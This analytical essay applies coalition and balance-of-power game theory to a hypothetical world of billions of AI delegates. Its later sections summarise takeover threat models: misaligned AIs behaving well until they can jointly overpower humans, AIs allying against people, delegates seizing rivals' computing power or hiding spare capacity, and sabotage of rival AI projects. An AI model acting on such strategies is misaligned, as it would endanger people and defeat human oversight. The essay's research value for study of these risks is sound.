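Wagner showed that when total resources are fixed, systems of two, three, four or five actors can all be stable. He also found that conflicts of interest help stability. The victim in his game survives because its attackers can't trust each other with the winnings. He suggested the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

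With two agents, both survive only if each holds exactly half, since otherwise the larger absorbs the smaller. With three, all survive as long as nobody holds more than half. A fourth agent can be unsafe even then. Suppose four delegates have 100, 91, 89 and 20 units, so that half is again 150. Any two of the larger three can win without the smallest, and adding the smallest never turns a losing side into a winning one. If the other three attack it, it can't save itself by giving its units to one of them, because even the strongest would then have only 120. This may help explain why Wagner found that, in a well-defined sense, the most stable system has three actors.

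He also found that for each number of actors at least one distribution of power brings peace as well as survival, and that the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal. The split of 150, 70 and 80 fits that description. It gives little reason to hope that agents of similar strength will keep one another in check, because peace there depended on letting one agent hold half of the total.

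The payment also works badly in a large population of equals. Victims as a group can keep *R*/2 minus the combined holdings of all the attackers except the one they pay. If 4,000,000,001 of eight billion delegates with one unit each attack the other 3,999,999,999, the victims would have to give one attacker all 3,999,999,999 of their units to bring it to half the total. Wagner's results cover at most five actors, and this arithmetic suggests that the protection depends on having an attacker large enough to be worth paying.

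An agent that holds exactly half of the resources can also become dominant by growing slightly faster than the others. If Ana's delegate grows by 10% and the others by 5%, the split of 150, 70 and 80 becomes 165, 73.5 and 84. Ana's delegate then has more than half and can absorb them both. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose added unequal growth to the theory in *The Balance of Power* (1989), along with preventive war, the costs of war and geography. They still concluded that both kinds of stability are possible, but their definition of resource stability allows the distribution to change when some economies grow faster than others. Among delegates, a transfer of computing power might itself make growth more unequal, since the recipient can use it to earn or seize more later. James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) studied this kind of bargaining, with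 territory as its example.

### Coalitions that no subgroup can take over

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a society in which no institution can enforce agreements. Each person has a fixed amount of power. A group with more than half of the total power can remove everybody else for good, and the survivors share the spoils, for example in proportion to their power. But a subgroup with more than half of the winning coalition's power can then remove the coalition's other members, and so on until nobody wants to go further.

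The coalition that remains must be self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup could profitably break away and take over. The test starts with the smallest groups and works up, and a coalition passes if it contains no smaller coalition that is both self-enforcing and strong enough to take over. If several coalitions pass and each could defeat the agents outside it, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares.

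A single agent passes trivially. A pair fails unless its members are exactly equal, since the stronger one removes the weaker and keeps everything.

A coalition of three agents can hold together because no two of them could form a stable pair. Suppose Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's delegates have the same strengths as before, 5, 4 and 3. Ana's and Ben's could easily remove Chloe's, but Ana's would then be stronger than Ben's and would remove it too, so Ben's refuses to help. Chloe's would refuse to join either of the others for the same reason. All three stay because none of them will team up with a partner that it couldn't beat alone.

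A fourth delegate, Dan's, upsets this in ways that depend on its strength.

| Strength of Dan's delegate | Ruling coalition | Shut out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's | Dan's |
| 2 | Ben's, Chloe's, Dan's | Ana's |
| 0.5 | Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's | Dan's |

If Dan's agent has strength 10, an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, it is stronger than any two of the others together. None of them will risk joining it, and the three have a combined 12 against its 10. At strength 2, Dan's can form a trio with Ben's and Chloe's in which no member dominates, since Ben's 4 is less than the combined 5 of the other two. The trio has 9 against Ana's 5, and its members get larger shares than they would alongside Ana's. At strength 0.5, Dan's is too weak to restrain anyone, because Ben's 4 would beat Chloe's and Dan's combined 3.5.

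An agent can therefore lose by becoming stronger. In another of their examples, five people have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and the strongest belongs to the ruling coalition. If that person's power rises to 40, the people with 10, 15 and 20 form the ruling coalition instead, and the strongest gets nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people might want to give up some power in advance. A delegate in this position might do better not to buy more computing power, provided the others could see that it hadn't.

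They illustrate the model with Stalin's Politburo, the Soviet Union's top ruling body. They imagine five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. This coalition is self-enforcing because the four weaker members have a combined power of 22, just enough to restrain the strongest. If any of those four dies, the strongest can remove everybody else. If the strongest dies instead, the three weakest remove the member with 10. They compare the first case with the purges that followed the suicides of two Politburo members, and the second with the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, the powerful security chief whom his colleagues had executed after Stalin died. The parallels are close, but they chose the powers to fit events that had already happened, so the example doesn't test the model. They also concede that competition between two factions could explain another of the purges.

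### Why nearly equal agents form groups of 1, 3, 7 or 15

When agents are so nearly equal that a larger group always has more power than a smaller one, the test implies that a subgroup can take over if it has more than half of the members. Exactly half is also enough if that half is slightly stronger.

1. A group of one holds.
2. A group of two fails, because the slightly stronger member can take over.
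3. A group of three holds. A takeover would need two members, and a group of two doesn't hold.
4. Groups of four, five and six all fail, because a group of three inside them can take over and then hold. In a group of six, the three have to be a slightly stronger half.
5. A group of seven holds. A takeover would need at least four members, and groups of four, five and six don't hold.

The same steps repeat from there. If the last size that held was *s*, every size from *s* + 1 to 2*s* fails, and the next to hold is 2*s* + 1. Starting from 1, the sizes that hold are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, which are the numbers of the form 2^*k* − 1 for a whole number *k*.

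With eight billion delegates of nearly equal strength, the largest number in the series that fits is 2^32 − 1, or 4,294,967,295, since the next is about 8.59 billion. So about 4.29 billion delegates would form the ruling coalition and exclude the other 3.7 billion. The excluded delegates would be slightly stronger than the members, because the coalition that forms is the weakest one able to win.

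The outcome also depends on the exact number of delegates. With 8,589,934,591 delegates, which is 2^33 − 1, everybody would be safe. If one person then deleted their delegate, half of those remaining could take over, stay in power and shut out the other 4.29 billion. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result that, under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses a single member. This matters more for delegates than for states, because states rarely appear or vanish, while people might start and delete millions of delegates a day.

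Small changes in strength are less of a problem, since a self-enforcing coalition survives them if they are small enough. But the series needs more equality than any large population would have. Agents are equal enough if the differences between each one's strength and the average add up to less than one average agent's strength. For eight billion delegates, the typical difference would have to be below one part in eight billion. Meta's planned auction of computing power would leave its users' agents far less equal than that. If power is unequal, a self-enforcing coalition can have any size except two. The figure of 4.29 billion therefore illustrates the logic at scale and isn't a forecast, though a large group could still shut out a slightly smaller one without exact equality.

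It is also hard to see how 4.29 billion delegates would find each other. In the model, they vote in turn on proposals that name every member. In practice, they would have to agree on one of an astronomical number of nearly identical lists, and each would want to be on it.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Both groups of models rely on agents being unable to make binding promises. If Ana's and Chloe's delegates, with 120 and 80, could promise to split Ben's 100 equally and then leave each other alone, they would end up with 170 and 130. Ana's delegate would gain more than it would from Ben's payment, which brings it only to 150, and Ben's delegate would be eliminated. This fits Wagner's warning that a system may become less stable when its members have better ways to make binding agreements.

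Binding promises can also hurt outsiders in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. In their example with agents of power 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest rule without the weakest. If the agents could make binding deals, the agents with powers 10 and 2 could shut out the other two, because their combined power of 12 exceeds the others' 11.

The models also assume that every agent looks ahead. With strengths of 5, 4 and 3, Ben's delegate can raise its share from 33% to 44% by helping Ana's delegate remove Chloe's. It refuses only because it sees that it would be removed next. If Ben's delegate is short-sighted, Chloe's has no protection. Looking ahead should be easier for delegates than for generals, but in a coalition of 4.29 billion the reasoning covers about thirty rounds of removals, and each delegate has to believe that the others will reason the same way.

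Whether a coalition holds together also depends on how certain the stronger side is to win. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) keeps the basic set-up of Acemoglu and colleagues for three agents but lets the weaker side win sometimes. If the attackers have total strength *a* and the defenders *d*, the attackers win with probability *a*^*r*/(*a*^*r* + *d*^*r*). A higher *r* makes the stronger side more likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as *r* grows without limit.

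With strengths of 5, 4 and 3 and *r* = 2, Ana's and Ben's delegates would beat Chloe's 90% of the time. Ana's would then turn on Ben's and win 61% of the time. Ben's delegate would therefore end up with everything in about 35% of cases, slightly better than the 33% share it has in peace, so it joins the attack even though it knows that its partner will probably destroy it.

At *r* = 5, Ben's agent would no longer accept that deal, but it can start a fight with Ana's on its own. Polborn and Polborn assume that the third agent may then join either side or stay out. Chloe's agent has a 25% share in peacetime. Once the fight starts, its chance of ending up with everything is about 16% if it joins Ben's, 10% if it stays out and 7% if it joins Ana's. So it joins Ben's in a war it would never have chosen, and Ben's ends up with everything 68% of the time. They suggest that the First World War may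 have begun similarly, with Serbia and Austria starting a fight that Russia and Germany were not keen to start but would join.

For most values of *r*, they find that no division of power among three agents is stable. A division can be stable only if *r* is intermediate and all three agents differ substantially in strength. Like Wagner, they find that inequality helps stability, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, nearly equal trios can last.

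Polborn and Polborn also read Soviet history differently from Acemoglu and colleagues. Kamenev and Zinoviev helped Stalin against Trotsky, and Stalin then broke with them and had them expelled from the party leadership. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, neither would have joined a coalition that was going to turn on him. If outcomes are uncertain, each could have taken a reasonable gamble and lost, which seems closer to how such struggles go. Attacks between delegates would be uncertain too, since neither side could fully measure the other's defences. The main weakness of Polborn and Polborn's model is that it lets agents choose only between fighting now and lasting peace, and rules out buying off an attacker.

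Easier defence can also be bad for the weak. Suppose attackers need more than two-thirds of the total power to win, which means more than twice the defenders' power. Ana's agent, with a power of 5, can then no longer remove Ben's, with 4, so the two can trust each other. Together they have 9 of the 12, so they remove Chloe's agent, which was safe under majority rule only because the other two couldn't trust each other. Acemoglu and colleagues make the general point that a higher threshold can shrink the ruling coalition. For nearly equal agents, a two-thirds threshold changes the series of stable group sizes to 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17 and so on. Fifteen agents would all survive under majority rule, but only eleven of them would if attackers needed more than two-thirds.

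Losses from fighting have a similar effect. These models assume that fights use up few or no resources. Suppose instead that the attackers lose 1 unit removing Chloe's agent, and that a war between Ana's and Ben's agents would use up 5. After the first attack, Ana's and Ben's would hold 11 units between them, with 6.1 belonging to Ana's. Ana's would have only 6 left after a war with Ben's, so it would stop there. High losses protect agents that can inflict them. Usually only strong agents can, so weak agents might be worse off than if fights used up nothing.

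Finally, both groups of models represent each delegate's power as a single number and add up the numbers of allies. But a delegate may be good at defending itself and poor at attacking others, or strong against delegates running on one AI model and helpless against those running on another. If Ana's delegate beats Ben's, Ben's beats Chloe's and Chloe's beats Ana's, one number per delegate cannot represent who beats whom. The models also assume that all coalition members contribute fully, though each would rather leave the effort to the others.

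### Why the models disagree about the weak

The disagreement is clearest for the four delegates with 100, 91, 89 and 20 units. In the balance-of-power models, the smallest is in danger because no attacker needs it and it can't buy one off. The strongest is safe because, if the other three attack it, it can give 59 units to the delegate with 91, bringing that delegate to 150, half the total, and keep 41.

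In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, when four agents have strengths of 100, 91, 89 and 20, the strongest loses everything. The other three can defeat it with their combined strength of 200, and their coalition holds because no member could beat the other two. The agents with 91 and 89 prefer the agent with 20 as a partner because it is just strong enough to stop the stronger of them from dominating the other, and it claims a smaller share of the spoils than the agent with 100 would.

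Most of the difference comes from whether power can be transferred. In the balance-of-power models, a victim can give resources to an attacker, and an attacker that gains too much becomes a threat to its own allies. This protects anyone who has enough to offer. Acemoglu and colleagues treat power as personal, like a reputation or a following. The losers' power disappears with them, so they have nothing to trade for their safety, and the winners are no stronger for removing them. After that, only the winners' relative strengths matter, so a weak partner can be worth more than a strong one.

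Delegates would have both transferable and non-transferable power. An attacker could seize their computing power and money, so fights over these might look more like the balance-of-power models. The quality of the model a delegate runs on can't be handed over, at least not by the user. If a group of delegates shut others out of a market or a shared service, it would gain their share of the business but not their abilities, which is closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues describe. A person with a free delegate and no savings would have little for an attacker to take, but might be a welcome ally in a dispute over access if their delegate was strong enough to tip the balance.

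## Why help may not come against an agent that seeks dominance

Real allies often contribute less to a fight than the coalition models assume. If one delegate starts taking over its neighbours, all the others gain when somebody stops it, even those that didn't help. People who rely on a balance of power among AI agents need this shortfall to be small, because their safety depends on the rest uniting against any agent that tries to dominate.

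### The hope that the rest will unite

The strongest agent may be able to beat any other agent one on one, but it can rarely beat several at once, so the hope is that the others will join forces against it. Multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization* offer some support for this. A larger empire grows faster in these games, so an early leader could in principle keep pulling ahead until nobody can stop it. Human players see this coming and gang up on the leader, and they often end up in two coalitions of about equal strength. Powerful AI agents that grew at different speeds might do the same.

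But players in such a game can talk to each other instantly, they care about little except winning, and losing an army has no consequences for them outside the game. A delegate would be spending its principal's money to fight, and most principals don't care whether their delegate is the third or the fourth strongest in the world.

The others may also have little time. Suppose six agents start with a strength of 100 each, and one doubles its strength every month while the others double theirs every two months. The other five combined are five times as strong as the leader at first, but the leader overtakes their combined strength after about 4.6 months.

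The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also prefer a world with many powerful AIs. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't share them, whereas about a tenth of a large surviving population would be on humanity's side. People might also gain some influence by joining coalitions of AIs that don't share their values, as small states do in alliances with larger ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this view tentatively, since a long war among AIs could kill human bystanders.

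Having a tenth of the AIs on humanity's side would help only if the other nine-tenths didn't unite against people. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would help if they did. He argues that if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

Karnofsky estimates that whoever builds the first AI able to do a human's intellectual work could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expects that hostile AIs would mostly behave well until they could win together, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks on their government, so people might see few signs of a coalition before it acted. He assumes that the AIs coordinate and asks what would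 follow, so his argument doesn't show that they would.

An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want. Some people have suggested playing several misaligned AIs off against each other by ensuring that each gains from betraying the others and helping humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against relying on this. Under the bargaining model, two AIs with clashing goals might divide what they want in proportion to their strength rather than fight. Humans might have too little to offer, or to threaten, to get a share.

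One objection is that selfish AIs would be rivals of each other as much as of humans, so those that partly share human values could form their own coalition. Another is that experts don't usually combine against the people they serve. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could use their greater skill to collude against their clients, but they mostly don't. However, they work under judges and professional rules, and AI delegates may have neither.

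Whether delegates help resist an agent that seeks dominance depends partly on how loyal each is to its own principal. But even a perfectly loyal delegate may not help, because it may be in its principal's interest to let other people's delegates do the fighting.

### Buck-passing in the 1930s

Buck-passing means leaving others to bear the burden of stopping a threat. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for it. A state may want to free ride, avoiding the burden while enjoying the safety that others provide. Or it may hope that its rivals exhaust each other and leave it relatively stronger. Their main example is the response to Hitler, when the Soviet Union, France and Britain each tried to leave much of the burden to others.

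In 1925, Stalin said that if war came, the Soviet Union should be the last to join, so that it could decide the outcome. When Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia in 1938, Soviet diplomats promised to help the Czechs if France did too. France would have done far more of the fighting than the Soviet Union, because it bordered Germany, while neutral Poland would have kept most Soviet troops out of the fight. Stalin expected France to hold out for a long time even without Soviet help. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin was stunned when France collapsed in 1940 and asked whether the French and British couldn't have put up any resistance at all.

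France had its best chance to act in September 1938. Czechoslovakia had 34 good divisions and strong fortifications, so Hitler would have needed most of his army to conquer it, leaving eight divisions in the west. France would have outnumbered them seven to one, and Germany's fortifications there were only 5% complete. France didn't fight, because Britain offered no help. A year later France went to war over Poland, although Germany then had 35 divisions available in the west and 11,283 bunkers instead of 517. By then Britain had guaranteed Poland and was enlarging its army, and the French expected it to send them a substantial force.

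French leaders also tried to draw Britain in. Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on the German line would be long and bloody, but told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that a joint attack would surely succeed. France left the invasion route through Belgium open, partly so that Britain would have to help defend it.

Britain, protected by the Channel, wanted to commit as little as possible and decide as late as possible. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war secretary, even suggested declaring irrevocably that no British army would go to the continent, because France would then have to fortify the rest of its border at its own expense.

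Hitler could therefore attack isolated countries one at a time, and his conquests made him stronger. By 1941, 40% of Germany's steel came from outside its 1937 borders.

Christensen and Snyder think the three governments were mostly making strategic calculations, which went wrong because the governments expected defence to be easier than it was. They argue that horror of bloodshed after the First World War doesn't fully explain the governments' behaviour, because bloodshed didn't trouble Stalin, and a French government concerned only with saving lives would have refused to guarantee Poland and hoped that Hitler went east. But they also admit that French leaders sometimes exaggerated German defences to justify a decision they had already made, and that even firm early threats might not have deterred Hitler.

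Richey (2020) applies the same theory in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*. He expects that America's allies in the region would probably pass the buck in a conflict, because he judges that defence has the advantage there.

Delegates could easily copy the Soviet promise to the Czechs. "I'll help if you do" sounds cooperative, but it passes the buck if the other party would do most of the fighting. Hoping that rivals exhaust each other might be less attractive to a delegate than to a state, because a winner that seizes computing power can use it at once, whereas a conquering army needs time to recover. That gives a careful delegate a reason to help, but it wouldn't persuade one that expects the victim to hold out, as Stalin expected France to.

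### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose that any one of *N* delegates can stop an aggressor by taking a loss of *c*, and that each delegate loses a larger amount, *b*, if nobody does. Each would rather act than see the aggressor win, but would most like another delegate to act instead. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

If the delegates are all alike and can't agree on who should act, the stable outcome is for each to act with a certain probability. Let *q* be the probability that a delegate stays out. Acting costs *c* for certain. Staying out costs *b*, but only if all *N* − 1 others stay out too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N* − 1). If one option were cheaper, everybody would choose it, so in the stable outcome the two must cost the same:

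*c* = *b* × *q*^(*N* − 1)

This gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). The table shows the results when stopping the aggressor costs a tenth of what each delegate would lose. This calculation, like the others about delegates here, is an illustration.

| Delegates who could act | Chance that each acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
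|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| Billions | Almost zero | 2.3 | 10% |

Adding potential helpers makes help less likely, because each relies more on the others. But the chance that nobody acts never rises above *c*/*b*, the ratio of the burden of helping to the harm it prevents, so somebody will nearly always help when that ratio is small. An aggressor can try more than once, though, and might need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of meeting no resistance, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will meet none.

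Delegates can talk, and could choose one of them to act. This arrangement is also stable. If everyone expects Ben's delegate to act, the others stay out, and Ben's acts because nobody else will. But each delegate would prefer that another be chosen, and an argument about this could outlast the attack. A rule fixed in advance, such as having the delegate with the most spare computing power act first, would avoid the argument, but a delegate might then hide its spare power to avoid being chosen.

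### When many must act together

An aggressor strong enough to seek dominance will probably be too strong for any single delegate to stop. Suppose stopping it takes five delegates out of ten, and each one that joins loses *c* whether or not the effort succeeds. Joining is worthwhile only if exactly four of the other nine join, because with fewer the aggressor wins anyway, and with more it loses even without the extra delegate.

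With *c* still a tenth of *b*, a delegate gains by joining only if the chance of making the difference is at least 10%. If the other nine each join with the same probability, the chance is that high only when that probability is between about 23% and 67%. Above that range, a delegate leaves the job to the others. Below it, too few others are likely to join for one more to matter. So if every delegate expects the others to stay out, they all stay out, and none would gain by joining alone. This can't happen when one volunteer is enough, because a delegate that expected nobody else to act would then act itself.

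In larger groups, a single delegate is less likely to decide the outcome. If 33 of 65 delegates must act and each decides independently, one delegate's choice decides the outcome at most 9.9% of the time, so joining is never worth this sacrifice. With 10,000 delegates, of which just over half must act, the figure is about 0.8%. With eight billion, it is about one in 112,000. A selfish delegate would then join only if that meant giving up less than about a hundred-thousandth of what it stood to lose if too few joined.

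A single large agent may be able to avoid these problems. Suppose that stopping an aggressor takes 1,000 units of resources, and that if nobody stops it, 999 small delegates would lose 5 units each and one company's agents would lose 3,000. The small delegates would gain by acting as a group, since they would lose 4,995 units between them, but none would spend 1,000 to save 5. The company would spend 1,000 to save 3,000. The small delegates would then benefit without contributing, but the company would be foolish to let the aggressor succeed just to spite them. Its position is like that of a superpower in Waltz's two-power world, which has to respond because nobody else can.

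Help may not come when people need it most, since the agent seeking dominance may itself be the largest. A rescuer may also keep what it takes from the aggressor and become the next threat. Even those able to act alone may hesitate. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers whether people who control the first very capable AI would use it to sabotage other projects before those projects became dangerous. They might lack the nerve, and an attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war.

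### Whether help would arrive in time

Help also has to come before the attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this timing in their Lag-Attack-Defence model, in which one of two AIs becomes able to act first.

- The attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- The lag is how far the rival's development trails the leader's.
- The defence time is how long the rival, once it is able to act, needs to secure itself.

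In the simplest version, an attack permanently disables a rival that hasn't finished its defence, and a finished defence stops every attack. The leader therefore prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The rival has to defend faster than the leader attacks to make up for its late start. The time each AI takes to become able to act makes no difference if it is the same for both.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples in which the lag, attack time and defence time are uncertain and each follows a bell curve. Assuming their figures are in days, the leader almost certainly prevails if the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, the leader's chance is about 0.3%, because the rival is usually safe after 18 days and the attack takes about 30.

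Someone who can't put numbers on these times can still judge which are likely to be longer. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In another example, a person who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days assigns a 92% probability to this condition being met. The leader might also win in some of the remaining 8% of cases.

Attacking is probably quicker than defending when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one security flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker found. The defender is reasonably safe only once it has found nearly all of them, which takes a large investment.

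A larger number of AIs favours defence. To end up alone, the leader has to disable every rival, dividing its resources among all the attacks. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, it would beat all ten only 35% of the time. An AI that isn't sure it is in the lead also has more reason to secure itself than to attack, since another AI may strike first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AIs uncertain about each other's capabilities. This contradicts the usual advice from bargaining theory, in which better information prevents wars. They explain that information helps only parties that can reach and keep a bargain, and they assume that their AIs can't. So the case for letting delegates read each other's code depends on whether the delegates can also make agreements that hold.

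This model is reassuring about a world of many agents, but two of its assumptions may not hold. It treats the chances as independent, though delegates on the same AI model share its flaws. It also assumes that the leader has to defeat everyone at once. Hitler didn't do that, and an aggressor that takes one weak delegate at a time can use what it gains against the next. Rivals in the model never help each other, so each is safe only because it defends itself.

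In a version of the second example with allies, the victim needs 20 days to secure itself alone but only 3 with their help, once they have agreed to act. Alone, it would usually need 35 days including the lag, against the attacker's 30, and the attacker would win about 87% of the time. If the allies help at once, the attacker's chance falls to 0.3%. The table gives the attacker's chances if the allies first need some days to agree and the victim can't do anything useful in the meantime.

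| Days needed to agree | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 17 | 87% |

Five days of talks do little harm, but after 17 days the victim would have been just as well off without allies, because the talks have taken as much time as the help saves.

Delegates might agree in seconds where governments take weeks. But if attacks speed up as much as negotiations, the attacker's chances stay the same. If principals have to approve each fight, a ten-minute attack may be over before the coalition gets their answers.

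### What could make help more reliable

One remedy is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it, as in a crowdfunding campaign that returns everybody's money if it misses its target. Nobody then risks contributing to an effort that fails because too few joined. Suppose ten delegates would each lose 100 units of resources to an aggressor, and stopping it takes 200 in total. If each pledges 20 on condition that all ten pledge, every delegate knows that if it refuses, the plan will fail and it will lose 100, so it signs.

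A pledge that needs everybody is fragile, however. If each delegate has a 5% chance of being unavailable, all ten sign only 60% of the time. The aggressor could also bribe one of them to refuse. If the pledge needs only eight signatures and the signers share the cost, enough delegates are available 99% of the time, but free riding returns because any one signature is usually unnecessary. A delegate that stays out can expect the other nine to provide eight signatures 93% of the time. Its 7% risk of losing 100 is an expected loss of 7, while signing would require it to pay 20 or more.

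The pledge also has to state what each member will contribute, or some will offer only what the Soviet Union offered the Czechs. Without a common enforcer, making sure that members contribute once the fighting starts requires either deposits made beforehand or delegates that can bind themselves.

Easier negotiation would also help, because delegates could quickly settle who acts and who pays. Krier's 10,000 residents, whose agents form a bargaining group in a nanosecond, would avoid the 17-day delay. Principals would have to authorise their delegates in advance, and the delegates would need a channel that the aggressor couldn't block or fill with false messages. But the aggressor could also negotiate quickly, offering each ally a small payment to stay out. In a coalition of thousands, where no single member is likely to change the outcome, a very small payment might be enough.

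Delegates could also contribute computing power to a standing defence fund before any threat appears. If a million delegates each set aside 1% of their computing power, the fund would have the strength of 10,000 delegates from the first minute of an attack, without having to recruit anyone. But each delegate would be tempted to free ride by leaving the contributions to others. Protecting only contributors would give delegates a reason to join, but the aggressor could then take over the others one at a time, and their computing power might make it too strong for the fund.

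Someone would also have to decide when the fund may act. In the dispute between Ana's and Ben's delegates, each had reason to think the other was preparing an attack, and a fund that intervened on the wrong side would help the aggressor. Whoever controlled a fund strong enough to defeat any delegate would also be well placed to seek dominance. Members could reduce that danger by requiring many of them to approve each use, but this would bring back the delay the fund was meant to remove.

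Defensive help is less dangerous to give. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving defenders a head start with automated tools that find and repair security flaws. A delegate that has repaired a flaw in its own system could share the repair with others with almost no effort. If a delegate loses a thousandth as much by sharing as it would if nobody shared, then the chance that nobody shares is at most 0.1% by the volunteer's dilemma formula, however many delegates there are. However, a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so it protects only the delegates that install it quickly.

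## How one ally's first strike drags the others into war

Advance pledges and standing defence funds discourage buck-passing because allies commit to joining a fight before it starts. But if Ben's delegate attacks Ana's for a bad reason, allies that promised to fight beside Ben's are now at war too. Even an ally that promised nothing may have to join, because the defeat of Ben's delegate would endanger it.

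Chain-ganging means reluctantly joining an ally's war because the ally's defeat would leave one exposed. The name comes from the chain gang, in which prisoners are shackled together and a prisoner who falls off a cliff pulls the others with him.

### Why near-equal allies can't restrain each other

In his 1979 theory, Waltz described chain-ganging and buck-passing as the two opposite ways that alliances among several great powers go wrong.

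1. When several powers have similar strength, none is safe alone, so each counts on its allies' armies as part of its own defence.
2. If one ally goes to war and loses, the others must face the winner with a much weaker side.
3. They therefore have to join the war, whatever they think of the reasons for it.
4. Since the reckless ally also depends on nobody's approval, a threat to sit the war out doesn't restrain it. Carrying out the threat would ruin whoever made it.

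Waltz's example was the First World War. "If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow", he wrote, because without Austria-Hungary it would have been alone in the middle of Europe. Russia had to follow France for the same reason. Superpowers avoid this problem because they can survive losing any ally.

A simple rule shows when the argument holds. An ally should join if the gain in its chance of survival, times the value of survival, exceeds the cost of war:

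(*j* − *o*) × *V* > *c*

Here *j* is its chance of surviving if it joins, *o* its chance if it stays out, *V* the value it puts on survival, and *c* the cost of fighting.

Suppose Ben's delegate attacks Ana's, which is stronger, and Chloe's has to decide whether to help Ben's. Chloe's delegate values survival at 100, and fighting would lower its payoff by 20. If it stays out, it is destroyed only if Ana's delegate beats Ben's and then beats it too. These numbers, and the later ones about delegates, are only illustrative.

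| | Attack is easy | Defence is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana's beats Ben's alone | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that Ana's then beats Chloe's | 75% | 25% |
| Chloe's chance of survival if it stays out | 40% | 95% |
| Chloe's chance of survival if it joins | 80% | 98% |
| Value of the gain from joining | 40 | 3 |
| Decision when fighting costs 20 | Join | Stay out |

When attack is easy, Chloe's delegate ends up with 60 if it joins the war (80 minus 20 for fighting) and 40 if it stays out, compared with 100 if Ben's delegate had kept the peace. It can threaten to stay out, but Ben's delegate can see that Chloe's would do better by joining and will ignore the threat, just as a thief in Thompson's model ignores a victim who would lose more by punishing the theft than by accepting it. When defence is easy, Chloe's delegate gets 95 by staying out and 78 by joining, so the threat is believable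 and Ben's delegate knows it would fight alone.

### When attack looks easier than defence

Christensen and Snyder thought Waltz's theory was incomplete because it predicts that allies among several great powers will do too much or too little, but not which. They wrote that an explanation that fits any policy and its opposite doesn't explain anything. To predict which allies will do, they added the offence-defence balance, which they took from the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma.

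If governments believe attack is easy, they expect an ally to collapse before help can reach it, so they promise unconditional help in advance and plan to fight at full strength from the first day. If they believe defence is easy, they expect the ally to hold out alone, and they expect even a victorious attacker to be too weakened by the war to threaten them.

The example shows that both beliefs matter. Suppose Ana's delegate would have an 80% chance of beating Ben's, but would be so exhausted afterward that it had only a 10% chance against Chloe's. Chloe's delegate would then have a 92% chance of surviving if it stayed out and 80% if it joined, so it would stay out even if joining had no other downside.

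Governments act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence is stronger, and Christensen and Snyder think those beliefs were almost exactly wrong before both world wars. In 1914 governments expected quick victories, although defence was strong. In the late 1930s they expected another stalemate, although tanks and aircraft had made attack easier. One reason is that people expect the next war to resemble the last one. Another is that armies tend to prefer offensive plans, and civilians had much less control over armies in 1914 than in the 1930s.

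A world of several powers can avoid both failures. In the late 1880s Germany attacked nobody, because each of its possible opponents looked too strong to conquer. Defence also looked strong in the 1930s, but mainly to the countries that wanted to keep the peace, while Hitler was more optimistic about attacking. Believing that defence is strong seems to keep the peace only if the would-be attacker believes it too.

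### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally fears both abandonment, in which its partner deserts it, and entrapment, in which its partner pulls it into the partner's own quarrel. The political scientist Glenn Snyder (not the Jack Snyder who wrote with Christensen) analysed these fears together in 1984, because reducing one tends to increase the other. A firm promise makes a partner more likely to stand by you, but it also ties you to whatever the partner does. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines how a weaker ally can manage both risks at once, through a study of South Korea during the nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea.

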